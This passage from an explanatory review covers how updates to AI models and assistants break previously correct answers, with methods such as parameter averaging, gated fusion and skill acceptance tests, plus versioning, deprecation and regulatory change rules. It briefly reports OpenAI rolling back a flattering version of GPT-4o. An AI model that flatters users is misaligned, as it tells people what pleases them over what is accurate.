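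They also trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. One variant copied the old model on every example, including its mistakes, and another copied it only on the examples it got right. Both did worse than the simple penalty, and the researchers attribute this to the old model's unreliable probabilities.

The penalty has no effect if the old model got every training example right, because all the examples then gain the same extra weight. If a classifier has nearly memorised its training sentences, the developer would need to record its answers on sentences it was not trained on.

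### Averaging the old and new parameters

To reduce the regressions that remain when developers retrain on old and new examples together, Schumann and colleagues propose two steps. They continue training the old model on all the examples, instead of starting afresh, and then average each parameter of the result with its old value:

final parameter = α × old value + (1 − α) × new value

The average equals the new model at α = 0 and the old model at α = 1. It works only because the new model started from the old one, which keeps their parameters close together. When the researchers averaged the old model with one trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed for values of α between 0 and 1.

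Averaging cut regressions from 3.2% to 1.4% of requests on a set of assistant requests that grew from 47 intents to 60. The compatibility score rose from 0.95 to 0.98, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.2%. The method also worked when the researchers added only new example sentences, cutting regressions by more than half on all three datasets. It failed in one case, when they added a fourth topic to a classifier of news articles and regressions stayed at about 3.5%. α also cannot be set too high, because the old model was not trained on the new intents, and accuracy on them drops quickly once the old model's parameters dominate the average.

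Averaging doesn't make the assistant more expensive to run. Developers can also change α after training, for example if users complain about regressions, whereas changing λ in the dissonance loss requires retraining.

### Using the old model's answers

Other methods work on a model's answers. An ensemble combines the answers of several new models trained with different seeds. Distillation trains a new model to match another model's probabilities. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (Lai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) compared both with a new method when replacing a language model with one three times as large. On one task, judging whether a passage answered a question, an ordinary update caused regressions on 2.7% of the examples. Distillation from the old model lowered this to 2.3%, an ensemble of five new models to 2.0%, and an ensemble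 of 20 to 1.8%.

Ensembles soon stop helping because they mainly average out the randomness of training. They can't remove regressions caused by differences in size or design between the old and new models. Running 20 models also takes about 20 times as much compute as running one.

Gated fusion keeps the old model running and mixes its raw scores with the new model's:

combined score = (1 − g) × old score / T + g × new score

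T is a fixed number that scales the old scores. A small network computes g, between 0 and 1, for each request, and is trained to lower g where the new model tends to fail and the old one doesn't. On the same task, gated fusion cut regressions to 0.7% with no loss of accuracy. Across three tasks and two kinds of upgrade, it removed 62% of regressions on average.

Gated fusion requires running both the old and new models for every request. When the researchers removed the old model after training, the regressions returned. Storing the old model's past outputs only partly replaced running it. In one upgrade, gated fusion reduced regressions from 1.6% to 0.7% with the old model running, and to 1.3% with its outputs stored for half of the test sentences. Stored outputs would suit an operator who repeats the same requests.

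Some assistants convert a request into a structure instead of a single intent. In a request for directions to a concert, for example, the intent to find the event is nested inside the intent to get directions. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) proposed backward-congruent re-ranking for these assistants. The new model generates ten candidate structures, and the system returns the one with the highest probability under the old model.

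Re-ranking cut regressions on navigation and event requests from 3.2% to 0.7% when a larger model replaced a smaller one. Distillation cut them to 2.0% and an ensemble to 2.7%. Re-ranking also raised accuracy slightly, even though the weaker model made the final choice. This may be because the two models make mistakes on different candidates. The system has to generate ten candidates and keep both models in memory, but scoring the candidates is about five times as fast as generating them.

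| Method and update | Old accuracy | Accuracy: ordinary update → protected | Regressions: ordinary update → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, 13 assistant intents added | 68.8% | 83.9% → 83.2% | 3.2% → 1.4% |
| Averaging, 7 banking intents added | 80.0% | 86.5% → 86.0% | 2.8% → 1.0% |
| Gated fusion, larger model | 90.7% | 92.2% → 92.2% | 2.7% → 0.7% |
| Re-ranking, larger model | 85.7% | 87.0% → 87.5% | 3.2% → 0.7% |

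### Extensions to large language models

These results all predate 2025 and come from models that are tiny by current standards. Running a second model is much more expensive when each one is a large language model, so later work tends to adjust the new model instead.

*MUSCLE* (2024) deals with companies that fine-tune a general model for a specific task and must repeat this when the general model changes. It trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on top of the new general model. The training aims to preserve the new model's higher accuracy while keeping it close to the old task model wherever the old one was right. *ReLoRA* (2026) focuses on rebuilding adapters quickly and treats an adapter as ready when its quality reaches a set threshold. If quality is measured as an average, an adapter could reach the threshold and still get many questions wrong that the old model answered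 correctly.

Adding a category remains difficult. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, explains that each new category narrows the margins between existing ones, so a slight shift can overturn even a confident answer. Training that preserves the old margins reduces regressions but may leave the model worse at the new categories.

A safer design is to limit what the new ability can change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds the ability to decline unanswerable questions about images. It doesn't retrain the model that answers, and the only new output is a refusal. The researchers set the threshold for refusing by checking how many correct answers it would suppress on held-out images.

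*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when a model answers can predict which answers an update will break, and found none that worked everywhere. Developers therefore have to rerun old requests to find these answers. Those who rent a model through an API have little alternative anyway, since they usually can't average its parameters or change its loss.

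### Admitting a skill only within a regression budget

Developers can still control which skills an agent receives. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own skills, where each change must pass a test. After every 48 practice tasks, a language model sorts the agent's failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill. The agent then repeats up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had failed and half passed, with the current skill library and with each proposed version.

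Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that now succeed, and R the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. The subscript 0 marks the current library and c the proposed one. The system accepts an edit only if:

(F_c − F₀) − (R_c − R₀) > 0 and R_c ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library gives F₀ = 2 and R₀ = 1. An edit with F = 9 and R = 2 has a net gain of six tasks, but the system rejects it because R has risen. It accepts an edit with F = 5 and R = 1, whose net gain is only three.

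The researchers tested this on tasks that involve looking up and changing simulated hospital records. With both conditions in place, the success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. When they removed the second condition and required only a net gain, the rate reached 81.8%. With no acceptance test, it reached 63.5%, or 40.1% if the system made only one proposal at a time. The stricter rule gave the best final result, but its seven-point lead over the net-gain rule is uncertain because each version had only a few training runs.

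Testing the edits took about 411 agent runs for every 48 practice tasks, but the finished libraries averaged only five skills. The method gave almost no benefit on open-ended command-line work, where failures don't recur in a form that a skill can fix.

The budget also lets some regressions through. It compares totals, so an edit can break one old task if it repairs another. And a sample of 18 passed tasks misses many regressions. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks the agent used to do, there is about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) that all 18 still pass.

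### Hiding skills that are likely to hurt

An acceptance test gives one verdict for the whole library, but a skill can help with some tasks and harm others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, present a system called ASSAY that decides separately for each task. They give an agent 15 practice tasks with each of 12 random selections from its library, a total of 180 runs. For each skill and task, they calculate:

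effect = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

When a new task arrives, ASSAY finds the eight most similar practice tasks and averages each skill's effects on them, giving more weight to the closest tasks. It then hides the skills with a clearly negative average.

One skill had the agent check that names in a note matched the user's contacts before requesting payments. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about splitting expenses, where names were ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks that used a single app. The average over all tasks was −0.03, so a developer looking only at the average would have thought the skill was harmless.

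On 417 difficult tasks in simulated consumer apps, GPT-5.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time without skills, 49.9% with a skill library produced by an earlier method, and 66.4% with ASSAY. Hiding skills accounted for only part of the improvement, since the researchers also reorganised the library and added hand-written templates. On an easier set of tasks, hiding skills accounted for 7.5 of the 15.5 percentage points gained.

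Wang and colleagues report that for over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills, the estimated effect varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, and conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because each estimate rests on about five runs with the skill and seven without, and chance alone could easily produce such a range across 15 tasks. Hiding the skills with the best scores, instead of the worst, lowered success by 4.7 points, which is better evidence that the estimates contain real information.

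The estimates apply to one model, so developers would have to repeat the 180 runs after a model update. In a customer-service test, ASSAY did not change the success rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though gains on some tasks could have cancelled out regressions on others.

### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed list of requests that developers run before and after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite that covers core workflows and past failures and reruns automatically when the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the document collection changes. For an assistant that learns, developers should also rerun the suite when the assistant gains a new intent or skill.

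The test suite should include common requests and rare ones where a mistake would be serious. Requests that looked alike caused most of the failures in *Skill++*, so developers should also include the old requests that most resemble the new capability. *CASPER* (2026) favours tracking groups of related requests on which the assistant should do uniformly well or badly. A single answer may change by chance, and an average over all requests can hide a group that has failed completely.

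Past incidents make good tests but can be hard to reproduce. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that records an agent's run and replays it, running live only the parts a developer chooses, so the developer can check whether a fix works while everything else stays the same. In its benchmark of six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row. But full replay doesn't call the model, so it can't show how an updated model would behave.

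The suite should check what the assistant did, not its exact words. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to tests of properties that should hold in every run. At the help desk, one such property might be that the assistant never unlocks an account without checking the user's identity. Developers should check the grading too. When Tank and Nama regraded 663 spreadsheet results that contained formulas and had been marked as failures, they found that 226 were correct. For skills, they recommend comparing three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and the full library. The descriptions-only condition shows whether descriptions alone change answers.

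Suppose the help desk's developers have four requests in their suite and run each 20 times on both versions. They estimate how often people make each request and how much working time a wrong answer wastes.

| Request | Times a week | Minutes lost per wrong answer | Old version right | New version right | Change in minutes lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten password | 100 | 5 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | +75 |
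| Locked account | 30 | 20 | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −420 |
| Overtime rules | 10 | 30 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −30 |
| Restarting a filling machine | 4 | 480 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | +192 |

For the first row, the failure rate rises by 15 percentage points, so 100 requests produce 15 more wrong answers, each of which loses 5 minutes. Accuracy across the suite rises from 75% to 89%. Weighted by use, the improvement is smaller, from 26 wrong answers a week to about 19. The update saves 450 minutes on two kinds of request and loses 267 on the others, a net saving of 183 minutes.

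The developers could release the update on that basis, but they would do better to investigate the two losses first. Restarting the machine comes up only four times a week, yet it accounts for most of the harm. Wrong answers that could injure someone should have a separate limit that savings elsewhere cannot offset.

Neither loss is certain yet. If the two versions were equally reliable at the machine question, the new version would still account for both failures about 24% of the time. The null test described earlier would show how much the old version varies by itself. More runs would also help. If the old version made no mistakes in 100 runs and the new one made ten, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

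Statistical tests of an agent's total score can miss regressions on individual tasks. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in an agent's quality. With a skill library, Tank and Nama's MiniMax agent solved 45 spreadsheet tasks it had failed without one, but failed 41 it had solved. Their test found no significant difference between these two counts (p = 0.75), so the library caused no regression by *AgentAssay*'s definition. The 41 losses would still matter to people who needed those tasks, so developers should report both counts beside any overall test.

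### Protecting old mistakes

A compatibility score counts only answers that used to be right, so it doesn't require a model to keep old mistakes or improve more slowly. Critics can still object that strict compatibility has these effects, and the arithmetic supports part of their objection. The change in accuracy depends on gains minus regressions, so a method that reduces regressions without changing accuracy must reduce gains by the same amount.

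These methods pull the new model towards the old one whether or not the old answers were right, so they bring back some of the old model's errors. In the earlier results, an ordinary update corrected old mistakes on 4.2% of examples, compared with 2.2% for gated fusion. Re-ranking reduced such corrections from 4.5% to 2.5% of examples, even though accuracy rose. Lai and colleagues warn that their method may also inherit social biases from the old model.

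An operator who has learned which old answers to check may still prefer the protected version, but the two versions are about equally good for someone new to the assistant.

How far to protect old answers should depend on the harm a new error would do. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, give a rule for deciding when to replace a stored answer:

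replace it if P(new answer is right) / P(old answer is right) > cost of a regression / benefit of a gain

Suppose the new answer has a 60% chance of being right and the old one 10%, a ratio of 6. If a regression counts twice as much as a gain, the system should switch. If it counts ten times as much, the system keeps an answer that is probably wrong. Weighting regressions that heavily may make sense for restarting a machine, but doing so for every request would preserve many mistakes for little benefit.

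Evidence is mixed on whether protecting old answers slows learning. Preserving margins can leave an image classifier worse at new classes, and averaging parameters lowered the 60-intent assistant's accuracy by 0.7 points. But the agent in *GRASP* ended up more accurate with a hard limit on regressions than without one, probably because each accepted skill became part of the base for the next.

A test suite can also block improvements if nobody maintains it. When a company changes its overtime rules, the old answer becomes wrong, and a suite that still lists it as correct will count the correct new answer as a regression.

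## Release practice, user control and rules for systems that keep learning

A test suite can't contain every request, so some regressions will get past it. The operator has to decide how changes reach users and what the assistant may do without asking them.

### Fixed versions and names that move

Version pinning lets a customer stay on one fixed version of a model or assistant, which protects against updates to the model itself. Businesses using Claude through Anthropic's API request a model by an identifier such as "claude-sonnet-5". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, that identifier always refers to the same set of parameters, and an updated model gets a new identifier. Undated names for some older models, such as "claude-opus-4-5", are aliases that point to the most recent dated version. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved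 its aliases within a week of a new release, so a developer who used one could get a different model without changing any code.

OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists updates to the alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends the alias for trying out improvements but advises businesses to build on named models.

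Pinning a model doesn't freeze the skills, system prompt or memories it is given, and its answers can still vary from run to run. The provider can also change the software around the model. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software may change while the model identifier stays the same, and tells customers to suspect such a change first if a stable model starts behaving differently. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the model names but advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

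For assistants built on intents, Watson Assistant, since renamed watsonx Assistant, offered three training algorithms called Beta, Latest and Previous, according to IBM's 2022 documentation. The setting fixed the training method but not the trained classifier, so adding an intent could still change old answers. The choice was also temporary, because in March 2023 IBM released a new Latest version, relabelled the old one Previous and stopped offering the earlier Previous version for training.

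IBM used to retrain an assistant's classifier only when the customer edited the assistant, so many old assistants never benefited from better algorithms. It then began retraining any classifier that had gone six months without retraining. IBM expected most users to notice nothing but acknowledged that accuracy might change. An assistant could therefore start answering the same question differently even if nobody had edited it.

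Even customers who kept the same algorithm could see changes. In May 2023 IBM moved the service to a newer version of Java, and Spanish dates changed from "18 abr. 2021" to "18 abr 2021", which could break a program that reads them.

### How long an old version lasts

Providers eventually withdraw pinned versions too. The table compares OpenAI's API policies and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with IBM's 2022 arrangement and recent withdrawals from ChatGPT's menu.

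| Service | What the customer can fix | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | A dated or named model | At least 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic API | A model | At least 60 days |
| Watson Assistant (2022) | The training algorithm | No fixed period; Previous ends when the next version appears |
| ChatGPT | A model, while it is in the menu | 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5, 90 for o3 |

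OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December 2026, but only three months' notice for the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027, a year after its release.

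Once Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, so a customer who ignored the notice gets an error rather than an answer from a different model without warning. Pinning therefore replaces a series of small, unpredictable changes with one large change on a known date. The customer can test for that change in advance, but may face regressions from several releases at once.

Keeping old versions indefinitely would avoid this, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models served. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of claude.ai. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

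Old versions can also keep known faults. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A customer who freezes an assistant at one version gives up improvements too. In the help desk example from the discussion of regression suites, refusing the update would avoid its new errors but give up larger time savings.

### Staged release and rollback

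In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for problems before extending it to more. This limits the harm from regressions that testing missed, whether they come from a new intent, retraining or a new model. But it mainly finds frequent problems. Suppose the help desk's developers give the update to 5% of staff. Staff ask about forgotten passwords 100 times a week, and the new version fails on 15% of those questions, so the trial group would see about three failures a month. Staff ask about restarting the filling machine four times a week, and the new version fails on 10% of those questions. The trial group would see one such failure in about 50 weeks, although a wrong answer about restarting the machine is the most costly mistake on the list.

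Developers can update one team at a time so that people who work together have the same version, but the developers then learn only how the update handles that team's requests.

Rolling back to the previous version can reverse regressions from any change to the system, provided the developers kept the old version of everything that changed. If they added a skill and updated the model in the same week, restoring only the model leaves the new skill in place. A rollback can't undo actions the assistant has already taken, such as unlocking the wrong account.

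A rollback changes the answers users get, just as any other update does. In the earlier example with 300 regressions and 500 gains, it would restore 300 answers and break 500. Rolling back may still be right if the regressions matter more than the gains, as OpenAI judged when it reverted the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The case for it weakens over time as people come to rely on the gains.

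### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. The older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API.

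Users protested immediately. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. A new setting also restored GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

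*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o to find out what people felt they had lost. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building prompts around them. One, who used it in a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers also objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

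Lai argues that this loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest. The two kinds of language tended to appear together, but the study can't establish that one caused the other. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who use a hashtag demanding a model's return are not typical users. OpenAI had also changed the model, its tone and how ChatGPT chose between models at once, so we can't tell from the protest how users would have reacted to any one of these changes.

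On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose it, the share among subscribers was higher.

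Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", especially since OpenAI's current policy gives API customers at least three months for all but preview models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April. Developers using GPT-4o's last dated versions have until 14 January 2027, 11 months longer than ordinary subscribers.

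In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before withdrawing o3 and 30 days' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5. Enterprise and university customers can now switch on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But the company still moves old conversations to new models automatically, as it did when it withdrew GPT-5.1 in March.

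### Guidelines for changing an assistant

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from a project led by Microsoft, proposed 18 guidelines for designers. Under Guideline 14, designers should limit disruptive changes when a system updates or adapts. For example, a music service refreshed the suggestions below the song a listener had chosen but left the list above it alone. Designers should also tell users when the system adds or updates capabilities (Guideline 18).

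The researchers condensed 168 recommendations from company practice, articles and research into the guidelines. They then asked 49 design practitioners to check 20 products, including voice assistants and email, against the guidelines. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one.

This is evidence that the guidelines are relevant and that designers can apply them, but not that following them preserves trust. Guideline 14 was particularly hard to assess because most changes don't happen within a single session. Stronger support comes from Bansal and colleagues' game, where an incompatible update worsened players' results, and from the face recognition experiment, where people couldn't detect a change of model by themselves.

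An update notice helps users correct their mental models only if they can learn from it what has changed for their own requests, and it doesn't remove any cause of inconsistency. An operator can't tell from a higher accuracy figure which familiar answers have become wrong, and providers often can't tell her either. Mohanty and colleagues point out that it is impractical to test a model thoroughly in every field where people use it, which leads companies to update silently or describe changes vaguely. They also cite research on ordinary software in which unclear update notices confused owners of smart-home devices.

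Too many notices are probably as bad as too few, although there is little direct evidence about notices of AI updates. OpenAI's log for developers had 19 entries in October 2026. Most were about optional new features, and only one was about the change of model behind "chat-latest". The help desk could instead show a worker a notice the first time a new procedure handles her request, with a button for choosing the old one.

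### Memory, confirmation and fixed procedures

Letting users see and edit an assistant's memory addresses differences that come from their own history. Amershi and colleagues' guidelines 16 and 17 support this approach, since they call for designers to show how a user's actions will affect later behaviour and to offer overall controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves. The practitioners found that products often broke guideline 17. Memory controls can't reverse what a classifier or router has learned from other people, and they work poorly if users see only some of the memories that affected an answer, as in ChatGPT.

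Asking for confirmation before a newly learned action runs addresses routing errors, including those caused by a new intent or skill. The assistant may still misread the request, but the user can stop it before it does anything. Amazon's researchers avoided such questions in Alexa because they annoy people, so it makes sense to ask only when a mistake would cost more than the question. Amershi and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work by Eric Horvitz, one of their co-authors, on weighing the expected costs and benefits of acting against those of asking. A simple version of the rule is:

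ask if p × c × H > q

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions that the user would catch, H is the time a wrong action wastes, and q is the time the question takes. Suppose a question takes 10 seconds and a wrong answer about a forgotten password wastes 5 minutes. If users catch every error, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10/300, or 3.3%. If they catch only half, the threshold is 6.7%. For a machine restart that could waste eight hours, the threshold is below 0.1% whether users catch every error or only half.

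If an assistant asks for confirmation too often, users may start to approve without reading and catch a smaller share of its errors. Developers could therefore require confirmation for a new action's first few weeks and drop it once the action has proved reliable, but keep it for actions that are hard to reverse. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced an option for a model to approve or deny some of an agent's requests to use tools, based on the conversation and the risk. This saves the user time, but the reviewing model can make mistakes, and an update could change its decisions.

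For high-stakes requests, developers can replace generated answers with a fixed procedure. The help desk could answer every question about restarting the filling machine with the same engineer-approved instructions, or pass the question to a person. The reply would no longer vary, but the assistant would still have to recognise the request, and it might not do so consistently. A button labelled "Restart a machine" would avoid that step. Someone also needs to be responsible for updating the procedure, because it won't change by itself when the machine is replaced.

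Handling sensitive requests differently can make an assistant less predictable. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI wanted to give people in distress safer replies, but someone who had chosen GPT-4o could find that the assistant's manner changed when the conversation became personal.

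### Rules for products that learn after sale

Regulators also limit how some products may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer may need a new review for a significant change. Repeating this after every retraining would be slow, so the FDA accepts predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

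Akin's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In a hypothetical example, an assistant asks patients about their symptoms and tells a doctor which cases are emergencies. Its maker might plan to retrain it every three months, test it on 1,000 known emergencies and release the new version only if it recognises at least 950. In the plan, the maker would also assess whether retraining could make the assistant worse for some groups of patients. If the assistant was approved for adults, extending its use to children would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

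The FDA introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan in 2019 and finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The August 2025 version of the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to the agency's three main routes for authorising devices and explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance covers only software that counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. It doesn't cover a factory help desk or, usually, a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their health.

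The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two provisions on learning systems, both limited to uses it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a company might use an assistant to rank job applicants and then retrain it on data about the people hired. If the assistant wrongly ranks some kinds of applicant low, the company rarely hires them, and the new training data contain little evidence of the mistake.

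Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The FDA takes a similar approach.

The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An assistant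 that screens job applicants would probably fall under the earlier date. An assistant that serves as a safety component of a factory machine might also be high-risk, but one that only resets passwords would not be.

Neither set of rules directly requires an update to preserve old correct answers. The emergency assistant could meet the target in its plan both before and after retraining, yet miss a different set of 50 cases afterward. The manufacturer could prevent this by having the plan also limit how many previously correct answers can become wrong.
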